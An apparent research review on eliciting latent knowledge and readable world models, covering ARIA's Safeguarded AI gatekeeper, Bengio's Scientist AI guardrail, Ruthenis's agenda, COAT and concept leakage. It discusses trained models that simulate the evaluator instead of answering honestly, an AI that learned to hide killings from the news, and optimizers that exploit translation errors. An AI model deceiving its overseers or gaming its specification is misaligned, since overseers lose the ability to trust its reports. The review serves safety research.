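Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems for part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the machine's own model. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a machine can learn to predict, every machine that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a machine that simulates the evaluator. The second result assumes that the training method doesn't favour any machine over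 another that does equally well on the training conditions. Real methods have inductive biases, which might favour honesty or work against it.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the machine use the same variables, so the reporter problem can arise without a mismatch. A mismatch makes it worse, because it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about a variable the machine's model does not contain.

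### Do language models already have the right concepts?

Language models learn from human writing and use words such as "diamond" and "theft" much as people do, so they are less likely to lack a counterpart to a human concept than a machine trained only on sensor data. The best models also seem fairly consistent about what they believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many different responses, then tests how well a single stated probability can replace it. For the best models, the stated probability retains over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the other responses. It is a much poorer summary for weak models.

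This is encouraging, but the test compares a model's outputs with one another. A model could also pass by always answering as a well-informed person would. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that a model often contains relevant knowledge before its answers reliably express it, so the outputs may not reflect all of that knowledge.

A correct answer from a model is also weaker evidence that it shares a human concept than the same answer from a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. A model might define diamonds correctly and still classify a strange new material in a way no person would. A good grasp of human concepts does not favour the direct translator over the human simulator,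 since both need it.

Another reply is that nobody needs to write V down. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex, and mostly too implicit, for anyone to capture in a utility function. A commenter on Arbital's article thinks the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, where people are tempted to specify the world model by hand. The commenter argues that whatever process first taught a machine what a programmer is could teach it again after its model of physics changed.

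This is a good answer to the version with type-6 objects, because a learned concept does not have to be tied to a fixed format. But the machine would learn from human judgments and behaviour, which depend on what people notice. Wentworth's AI also learned its preferences from people, and it learned to keep killings out of the news. De Font-Reaulx also observes, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, that people care about far more than their actions can show, so a machine must predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. The commenter accepts that getting machines to pursue things in the world at all is a real problem.

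### Searching a million plans with a translation that is nearly right

A translation that is right almost all the time may still lead the machine to choose an unsound plan. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose τ wrongly approves 1 plan in 1,000, and the machine searches a million plans for the approved one with the highest score. About 1,000 plans are then wrongly approved. If any of them scores higher than every sound plan, the machine selects one of them.

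For instance, the best plan that makes real diamonds might produce 100 of them. A plan that makes a kind of glass that τ counts as diamond might score 10,000, because it isn't limited by the difficulty of making diamonds. The machine carries out the glass plan because it scores higher, and τ is wrong about that plan even though it is 99.9% reliable for a plan chosen at random.

The search does not have to be very large. If the errors are independent, the chance that it includes at least one wrongly approved plan is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n plans:

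| Plans searched | Chance of at least one wrongly approved plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

The condition about scores is essential. Suppose that 100,000 of the million plans are sound and the wrongly approved plans score no better than the sound ones. The search would then select a bad plan only about 1% of the time, since 1,000 of the 101,000 approved plans are bad.

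There are reasons to expect errors and high scores to go together, though how often they do is an empirical question. Physical limits lower the scores of sound plans but need not lower the scores of mistaken ones. This can happen even with a modest goal, such as keeping one diamond in a vault. A plan that protects the real diamond might succeed 98% of the time, while a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera might appear to succeed every time.

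One remedy is a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of taking the very best. In the illustration, the top 1% contains 10,000 plans, of which at most 1,000 are bad, so the risk of choosing a bad one is at most 10%. Choosing from the top 10% lowers that limit to 1%, but usually gives a less effective plan. Even a 1% risk may be too high if mistakes are catastrophic or the machine chooses often. A machine that took an independent 1% risk every day would have a 97% chance of making at least one bad choice within a year.

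In the discussion of *The core of the alignment problem is*, one participant doubts that the problems people would want a very capable AI to solve in the near term require extreme optimization. If that is right, a quantilizer or a short list of plans that people can understand may be enough for those problems. Christiano and colleagues agree that avoiding machines that choose incomprehensible plans would avoid the risk, but they worry that such machines may be so effective that somebody deploys them anyway.

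## Safeguarded AI and safety specified over an auditable world model

If people write the world model themselves, the jeweller's translation problem seems to go away, because the model already has a variable for diamonds and nobody has to find one inside a trained network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of safety plans that can work this way. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed one of them, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million.

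### A proof about a heating controller

A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a specification and a verifier in addition to the AI. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model. The world model m(s, a) gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next if the AI takes action a in state s. The specification ψ gives each policy π, or rule for choosing actions, a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or bounds this score, and the AI passes if the score is in a range that people have agreed to accept.

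A thermostat controls a room's heater, and the specification is "the room never falls below 16 degrees". Each hour, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The heater adds four degrees an hour. The room loses one degree an hour, or three if somebody has opened the window. Suppose the room starts at 17 degrees or more. If it is below 20, it warms by at least one degree. If it is at 20 or above, it cools by at most three degrees, to no less than 17. The room therefore never falls below 17 degrees, which meets the specification.

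This proof holds however often people open the window. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same treatment, called *nondeterminism*, for human behaviour in general. The model lists what people might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier checks every possibility. The model can stay readable because nobody has to predict people accurately. But a longer list makes a proof harder to find. If the list includes the heater breaking down, the room can fall below 16 degrees, so no proof exists.

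The guarantee applies to the real house only as far as the model describes the house correctly. If the modeller left out breakdowns and the heater fails, the room gets cold even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of error each day, that is about 69% over a year. But estimating ε requires judging how often unforeseen events happen.

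### Ways to get a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to get a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table's last column adds what each way implies about the variables.

| Level | Source of the world model | Who chooses the variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI's training data and design | Nobody explicitly |
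| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The training process |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it takes particular human-made models seriously enough | Mostly the machine |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps drafted by a machine, that human experts audit in full | People, or a machine with their approval |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | People or a machine, within limits set by physics |
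| 5 | There is none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody needs to |

One system can combine several levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it. The test at level 2 would not stop a machine from also using models whose variables nobody recognizes. This problem arises in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a plan for a machine that learns explanations of its data.

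Even if people can audit the whole world model, the translation problem returns if the specification contains learned parts. Dalrymple and colleagues have a separate scale for specifications, and one of its middle levels is a logical formula in which neural networks connect human concepts to physical states. People could read the formula "no person is injured", but a network they couldn't read would determine whether "person" referred to people.

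### Experts as authors

David Dalrymple, ARIA's first director for the programme, set out the original plan in his thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that makes sure another AI acts only within agreed limits. Experts in a field such as power engineering would write the gatekeeper's model of that field with help from AI assistants. The assistants would extract figures from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers, and suggest parts of the model. Teams of people would then audit the result, because every proof would depend on the model being correct about what could happen.

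Dalrymple proposed a "meta-ontology", a general framework in which experts define their own lists of the kinds of things that exist, because he thought any fixed list would be too simple for the world. Differential equations, for example, describe how quantities change without determining which quantities to use. The framework would combine them with structural causal models, Markov processes, Petri nets (diagrams of how items move through a process) and several other modelling languages. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) asks for a framework that can describe electrical transmission lines, the movement of goods, epidemics and delays in business processes. Models of different fields should also connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in a power grid model.

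Experts would audit a model with software that lets them inspect and edit it, look at sample runs and search for unsafe behaviour that the specification allows. The software would also keep a history of changes, as version control does for code.

Experts will often be unsure which of several models is right. Suppose winter demand stays steady in one model of a power grid, while heat pumps raise it in a second. An AI controller has a 0.1% chance of causing a blackout in the first model and a 5% chance in the second. If engineers give the first model a probability of 90%, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, which would meet a limit of 1%. If they have no basis for such a probability, they can require the controller to meet the limit in both models, but it would fail in the second. Dalrymple wanted the framework to handle both kinds of uncertainty, which he calls Bayesian and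 Knightian. Neither method accounts for a cause that is missing from both models.

When experts write the model, its variables stay familiar because an expert can use the same variable, such as "room temperature", in the model and in the specification. The formal language does not ensure this, since some of the languages that Dalrymple hoped to unify can express large language models and image generators, which nobody can audit line by line. The AI assistants' possible tasks also included "discovering compressed latent representations for data", so an assistant might propose something like the four variables that the Columbia researchers' system found in videos of a double pendulum. The auditors could reject such variables and perhaps lose accuracy, or accept them without knowing what they meant. The plan therefore avoids unfamiliar variables only if the auditors will reject a model that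 predicts well.

### Variables for a driverless car

Among the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is a driverless car with a "rulebook", a set of rules partly ranked by importance. For example, the car might cross a solid line to avoid a child. The researchers describe in general terms what the world model has to include. For three plausible rules, the variables would be roughly these:

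| Rule | Variables the rule needs |
|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | The position, speed and possible movements of every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle; the car's own position, speed and braking distance; weather and road grip; what the car's sensors detect |
| Obey traffic law | Lane markings, signals, speed limits and rights of way |
| Drive as the passengers would want | Their destination, how they weigh speed against comfort, and what they consider too risky |

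Most of the variables for the first two rules have standard names and ways to measure them, but people's preferences don't. Dalrymple and colleagues still include human preferences and objectives among the things to model.

Specifying the behaviour of the whole car rather than of each component helps, because engineers can require the car not to touch a pedestrian without defining what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. But the world model then has to include how often the car's vision network misses a pedestrian, and in what conditions. If the network relies on patterns that people can't see, engineers may not know what those conditions are. The car's safety would then depend on unfamiliar variables that don't appear in the specification.

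A rule against causing harm would need many more variables than a rule against hitting people. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point in which every outcome has a value from 0 to 1. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default value and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a lodger's night in a cold room has a value of 0.4 and a night in a heated one has a value of 0.8. If the default is 0.7, turning off the heating harms the lodger. If the default is 0.3, the same action would not count as harm. Somebody therefore has to choose the default, and the model has to contain everything that affects how good the night is, including whether the lodger agreed to the cold.

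### The cost of writing everything down

Dalrymple's criteria for early applications exclude many problems. Scientists should already broadly understand the problem and be able to measure it in enough detail, and the outcome should not depend too sensitively on small differences in starting conditions. Power grids and supply chains can meet these criteria. Predicting whether a chatbot's advice will harm somebody probably can't, because the answer depends on so many facts about the world.

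The work is also slow. ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a team that interviewed more than 80 professionals in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and looked for promising uses of AI. This covered the logistics of one industry. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.2 and TA1.3 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered £14.2 million for two to two and a half years of work on the modelling software and its user interface.

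The most serious drawback is that experts will overlook some causes. This has already happened in computing. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Both the paper and the ARIA thesis propose monitors that compare incoming data with the model, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the data and the model don't match. A monitor would detect a broken heater, because the room would cool when the model predicted that it would warm up. It would not detect the lodger's objection to the cold if no sensor recorded it.

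### The change of direction

ARIA had planned to give one organization £18 million to develop the programme's machine learning, including AI assistants for writing world models. Under the plan in ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), advanced AI would have stayed in a secure facility and produced narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. ARIA announced in November 2025 that it had stopped the selection process. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that AI had advanced faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway, so the programme should put more into its modelling and proof tools.

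ARIA later also dropped the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, for which its *Safeguarded AI TA3 Call for Proposal* (2024) had planned £8.4 million. The first-round projects were to run to their scheduled end. The programme had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. On its programme page, ARIA explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure.

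Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives another reason for the change, which is that governments and companies have become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper system. None of ARIA's reasons concerns the choice of variables or the difficulty of modelling the world.

The new thesis keeps the general modelling framework, the human audits and the monitors. Ammann expects auditing to focus on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proofs. The programme starts with software and aims to move on to hardware, then physical systems such as power grids. She hopes to repeat the success of seL4 on a larger scale. seL4 is a verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

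People are also least likely to encounter unfamiliar variables in software. Programmers have already defined what a password or an access permission is, so a proof about them needs no translation. If the new projects succeed, they will be good evidence that AI can find difficult proofs, but little evidence about whether people can write an adequate model of a hospital or an economy.

Modelling the wider world is still an ambition, but a more distant one. Even the original programme promised only a demonstration in at least one narrow field. Ammann now describes modelling climate, epidemics, ecosystems and economies as a further frontier, where the goal is to make models easier to audit and more useful for decisions, not to certify that an AI can act on its own. Because causes in these fields are uncertain, verification may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. An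 epidemic model could pass such a check and still omit a route of infection. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Proofs about models and events in the world

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are not achievable in the near term. His basic objection is that a proof applies to symbols. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check did not cover the landing itself or faults in the computer's transistors. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

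Biology is his main example of a system too complex to model. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state in enormous detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

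A reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the paper makes, since it mentions machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The reply is fair for that example, because a machine can check each order against a list of known dangerous sequences without simulating a body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that rejects any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. Dickson's objection applies to that system, because a list would miss dangers that nobody has identified yet.

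Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon solve the harder problems of modelling and measurement. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes how his group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted a short program from it and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. This avoids relying on an unreadable network when the task has an exact mathematical definition. It doesn't answer Dickson, because addition needs no model of the physical world.

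Dickson also objects that a buyer who receives a valid proof about a machine can't easily tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof. The programme now treats this as an open problem. Ammann writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general complaint that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both points are reasonable, but they are better reasons to use explicit models than to expect strong guarantees from them. A model that includes a lot of uncertainty may allow only a weak guarantee.

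They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is their best answer to Dickson's claim about complexity, at least for dangers that depend on careful planning. But their proposal needs an accurate model that people can also audit, and a dangerous AI might plan with variables that no auditor could check.

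## Learning a world model whose variables people can read

Experts who write a world model by hand use variables they understand, but they can include only what they know. Some researchers would rather have a machine learn the model from data in a form people can read. Two such plans are Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI and Thane Ruthenis's standalone world models. Most of the evidence on whether these plans could work comes from smaller systems that predict through named variables.

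### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the system.

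One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other AIs. Before another AI acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability exceeded a limit people had set. According to Bengio and colleagues, it seems impossible to define wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. The guardrail therefore depends on whether the variable it uses for "harm" matches what people mean by the word.

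To answer a question, the system should average over theories T, weighting each by how probable the data make it:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(T | data) P(answer | question, T).

Nobody could compute this sum over all possible theories, so a neural network learns to approximate it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the training objective has a single optimal solution, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it.

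The latent variables correspond to statements in natural language, such as "the lodger agreed to have the heating off". The system should explain what people write instead of imitating it. A sentence in the training data is then evidence that somebody wrote it, and a separate variable represents whether it is true.

Suppose a lodger is asked about the heating and replies "fine by me". In one theory, half of all lodgers really agree to such requests. Those who agree say "fine by me" 95% of the time, and those who don't still say it 60% of the time, out of politeness or fear. The probability of the reply is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 77.5%, and the probability that a lodger who gives it really agreed is (0.5 × 0.95)/0.775 ≈ 61%. A system that imitates people needs only the probability of the reply, but Scientist AI should give the 61% when somebody asks whether the lodger agreed.

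But the replies fit another theory equally well, in which 77.5% of lodgers agree and everyone says what they mean. In that theory, the variable called "agreed" only records whether the lodger said "fine by me". If the system starts with equal confidence in both theories, its answer is the average of their answers, 61% and 100%, or about 81%. That is the unique optimum, and more computing power would bring the network closer to it whether or not it was a good estimate. Only a better starting judgement or further evidence, such as an extra blanket on the lodger's bed, could separate the theories. Still, a 19% chance that the lodger didn't agree might be enough for a guardrail to leave the heating on.

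Bengio and colleagues expect the system's theories to be interpretable, as those of human science tend to be. The system would summarize its reasons, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify each step in more detail. This would help with theories too long to read in full. But good theories may use variables that people have no names for. The Columbia researchers, for example, could not identify two of the four variables their system found for a double pendulum. A fluent summary in ordinary words could describe a theory with such variables badly.

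### Why Ruthenis expects readable parts

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that people could align a powerful AI if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. They could find the variables they care about and train a new system to pursue those.

He relies partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of minds arrive at the same summaries of the world. He also argues that because an AI's planner and its various habits all have to use the same concepts, the concepts should be stored in a consistent format. People could then work out the format once instead of decoding each concept separately. A consistent format would help, but it doesn't show what the concepts mean. The Columbia system's four variables always came in the same format, and people still couldn't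 read their meanings from it.

Ruthenis acknowledges evidence that language models don't keep facts in a single, well-organized store. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. He suggests that researchers have overlooked such a store, or that one forms only in more capable systems. The second explanation makes his claim difficult to test on weak models.

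His later plan doesn't depend on finding such a store inside a neural network. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) proposes a process that outputs a world model as a program. Reading it would be like studying a huge piece of software while learning new physics from a textbook. The argument has three main steps:

1. People understand complicated things in chunks, such as a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. Each step is simple enough to hold in mind. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has a structure that allows this.
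2. The same structure gives the shortest complete description of the data, because a higher-level variable can record once what many lower-level ones share. A sufficiently good compression process should therefore find it.
3. If people measure length in a language they can read, such as Python, the process has to define any new vocabulary in that language. The cheapest definitions should be chains of simple steps.

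If 100 thermometers are split evenly between a kitchen and a bedroom, recording each room's temperature once, with a small correction for each thermometer, takes much less space than recording 100 full readings. But a program could also store the mean and difference of the two temperatures, and it would need only a couple of extra lines to convert them into room temperatures. Compression therefore only slightly favours the room temperatures, which are the variables the household would use, and the advantage doesn't grow with the number of readings.

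Ruthenis points out that translating a program from one language into another adds a fixed number of bits, however long the program is, and takes this as a reason to think a model can be made readable without becoming much longer. But the same fact lets a model use an unfamiliar vocabulary without becoming much longer. If a vocabulary takes 10 million bits to define and saves one bit per record, it makes up for its own length after 10 million records. Ruthenis replies that an opaque block of neural-network weights would be a long definition, because every weight adds to its length, and that a chain of simple definitions would be shorter. Whether it would be shorter depends on whether the world has the structure he assumes.

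The shortest description may also leave out the higher levels. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, and a small pattern called a glider can travel across the grid. The rules and the starting grid determine the whole history, so a complete description needs no variable for gliders. Such a variable would be more useful to a process that saw only part of a noisy grid.

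Very short programs are often hard to read, even when they contain the right variables. Code from competitions to write the shortest possible program is notorious for this. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it.

A commenter on the agenda cites Shane Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answers that a complex model can still have small parts that people understand separately. No one could hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but people can look up what they need. This is a fair reply to the theorem, but people wrote Wikipedia for readers and included explanations and repetition that a compression process would remove.

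### The unsolved parts of the agenda

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is to learn a higher-level variable from many examples of the lower-level ones. He considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognize a familiar structure when it appears in different data, such as a newspaper's front page, which describes different parts of the world each day. He says he understands this problem conceptually but has not yet formalized it.

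The last problem is to sort raw data into examples of the same structure. The problem is circular because a learner needs sorted examples to discover a structure, but needs to know the structure to sort them. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis calls the map of this problem "pretty blank". The natural-latents theorem assumes that somebody has already divided the data into suitable parts.

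Another commenter doubts that a model without goals could select what to include. For example, somebody who cared about wrinkled shirts could discover endless facts about wrinkles, and the data wouldn't show whether those facts matter. Ruthenis replies that people can choose data about the subject they want to understand, and can combine the model's concepts into new ones themselves. That seems workable for biology or physics. People's choice of data would then help determine the variables, as it did in the El Niño study.

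Ruthenis is more definite about why he expects success than about what would prove him wrong. In a 2023 post, he assumed the natural abstraction hypothesis but accepted that it might be false. In his agenda, he offers between $5 and $100 for pointing out flaws that change his mind, and says he might scale back the work if a powerful world model proves harder to make safe than he expects. He rejects the objection that advanced world models are inherently messy, because people can already understand their own. But people can recognize a face without being able to say how, and he concedes that parts of human world models may be understood only by intuition.

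A researcher in program induction, the field that has computers infer programs from examples, objected that the agenda would require a revolution in the field and asked which results would make it possible. Ruthenis answered in general terms that tools from another field can make a hard problem easy, and offered his specific reasons in private. AI-Newton shows that a program can build new concepts from written definitions, but people gave it positions, objects and a clock to start from, and the agenda has to start from much rawer data.

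### A language model proposes, an algorithm tests

A more modest approach takes the vocabulary from a language model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, describe a system called COAT, which they extended in 2026. (They are not the group that studied planetary orbits.) It starts with texts or images and an outcome, such as reviews of apples and the scores that came with them:

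1. A language model reads a few reviews with high, middling and low scores and proposes factors that might matter, such as sweetness. For each factor it writes a rule for scoring a review as −1, 0 or 1.
2. Another language model applies the rules to every review.
3. A standard causal discovery algorithm tests which factors carry information about the outcome that the others don't, and draws a causal graph.
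4. The system finds reviews whose scores the current factors explain badly, and the language model uses them to propose more factors.

The apple test had five correct factors. When GPT-4 proposed factors after reasoning about the examples once, it found 87% of the correct ones, and 81% of its proposals were correct. With COAT's tests and feedback, it found 80%, and 93% of its proposals were correct. The main gain was fewer wrong factors, and the overall score barely changed.

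COAT helped more with the direction of causes. Liu and colleagues built cases in which the true relation agreed or disagreed with common sense, and measured how often each method marked the ends of an arrow correctly. When an apple's taste affected its score, DeepSeek-V3 was right 80% of the time if asked directly, and COAT was right every time. When an apple's market potential affected its score, DeepSeek-V3 tended to reverse the direction and was right only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for COAT. Averaged over five cases, COAT's gain was 40 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3 but only 8 with GLM-4-Plus.

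The researchers also used COAT to estimate the effects of two marketing campaigns from customers' social media posts. The true effects were increases of 6.1 percentage points in website visits and 3.3 in purchases. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Who chose the factors | Mailing campaign | Text-message campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, three methods | 1.3 to 2.2 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
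| COAT with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| COAT with GLM-4-Plus | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| COAT with GPT-4.1-mini | 1.9 | 0.8 |

So readable variables from a machine can work as well as those that people choose, and sometimes better, though they were not always the same variables. In the mailing data, the factor that distorted a simple comparison was whether the customer was new, but COAT with GLM-4-Plus used shopping frequency and spending instead. However, the posts and the apple reviews were synthetic. GPT-4 wrote the reviews from factors that people chose, so another language model had a good chance of recovering those factors.

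On real data, COAT searched for causes of monthly changes in Pacific sea temperature. The language model wrote short programs that averaged a chosen measurement over a chosen region. The final graph had 13 factors, mostly from regions that scientists already link to El Niño, along with soil temperature, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be a new hypothesis. Unlike Chalupka and colleagues' algorithm, the language model was certainly trained on text about El Niño, so COAT's familiar factors are much weaker evidence that the data alone favour variables people recognize.

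### The assumption that everything has a name

Liu and colleagues prove that COAT eventually captures nearly all the information that the texts contain about the outcome. The proof assumes that, as long as some information remains, the language model has at least a probability p of proposing a useful factor in each round, and that every useful factor removes at least a share C of what remains. After t rounds, the remaining share is then typically at most about

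(1 − C)^(pt).

If p is 0.5 and C is 0.3, for example, that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, after ten rounds.

The assumption about p nearly settles the question in advance, because it implies that words exist for every pattern that predicts the outcome. If some pattern has no name and the language model can't describe it, p falls to zero and the search stops. In COAT's results, this looks the same as success, because COAT tests new factors only against others that the language model has proposed. A useful check would be to train an ordinary network on the same texts. If the network predicted the outcome much better than COAT's factors did, the factors were probably incomplete.

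### Named variables that carry something else

Concept bottleneck models, an older kind of network, make that comparison easy. One part of the network estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and the other part must predict the outcome from those estimates alone:

image → concepts → outcome.

Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues gave the design this name in 2020. They found that its accuracy relative to an ordinary network depended on the task and the training. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, an ordinary network chose the wrong species about 18% of the time. A bottleneck that learned concepts and species together was wrong about 20% of the time, and one that learned the concepts first was wrong about 24% of the time. On knee X-rays, bottlenecks graded arthritis at least as accurately as an ordinary network. A doctor could also correct a concept that the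 network got wrong, and the prediction would change to reflect the correction.

Training both parts of the network together gave a better score on birds, but it may also lead the first part to encode extra, hidden information in its concept estimates, because training then rewards that part for helping to predict the species as well as for estimating the concepts. In Spirtes and Scheines's cholesterol example, medium total cholesterol carries a 10% risk of heart disease if it is mostly HDL and an 80% risk if it is mostly LDL. A network whose bottleneck can output only "medium" has to predict the average, 61%, for both groups. If the bottleneck can output a number between 0 and 1, it could output 0.49 for the first group and 0.51 for the second. The network's predictions would then be as good as if the bottleneck had output HDL and LDL, but a doctor would see medium cholesterol in both cases.

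This is the concept leakage that Marconato and colleagues describe, and it undermines the doctor's corrections. If the doctor changed 0.49 to exactly 0.5, the predicted risk might jump even though the total cholesterol had hardly changed.

Restricting each concept to yes or no limits the problem, because ten such answers can carry at most ten bits. But it can also discard information needed for the prediction. Adding a few unnamed variables next to the named ones restores that information, though people then have to work out what the unnamed variables mean.

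COAT's scores of −1, 0 and 1 leave little room to hide extra information in the digits, but a scoring rule can still refer to the outcome that its factor is supposed to help explain. In a small study of 60 brain scans, one proposed factor was "contrast enhancement". Its rule gave 1 for enhancement "typical of a meningioma" and −1 for enhancement typical of a glioma, two of the three possible diagnoses. The language model could guess the tumour type and record its guess under the name of a visible feature. Liu and colleagues found support for the factor in the medical literature, but that doesn't show that the scores measured it.

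### When no existing word fits

Designers who insist on existing words for a model's variables therefore risk losing structure that helps the model predict, or keeping a label that no longer fits. Each plan handles this differently. A hypothetical example is a group of doctors who know about total cholesterol but have never heard of HDL or LDL.

COAT would lose accuracy. A language model trained on those doctors' writings would probably propose total cholesterol and no other variables, unless the records described the two components in some other way.

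Scientist AI could keep the distinction in its theories and report its uncertainty in the doctors' words. If they asked about a patient with medium total cholesterol, it would correctly give 61%. But setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium is an ambiguous intervention, so an answer about its effect would have to explain the ambiguity in terms the doctors didn't yet have.

Ruthenis would let the machine introduce new terms, each with a definition that leads back to terms people already know. This would probably work for HDL and LDL. The program could define them by the density of the particles that carry cholesterol in the blood, and the doctors could learn the terms as real doctors did. This plan requires more work from people than the others do, because they would have to learn the machine's vocabulary before they could say what they wanted.

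The definitions might also become too long or too strange to follow. In the discussion of the 2023 post, one participant expects a world model written out as text by a language model to drift towards "alien wordings, concepts, connections", and to become more wasteful and impractical the more people force it to stay readable. Nobody has measured how fast a model of the whole world would lose performance as people made it more readable. In the bird photographs, the loss was between 2 and 6 percentage points, with concepts that people had already chosen for telling birds apart.
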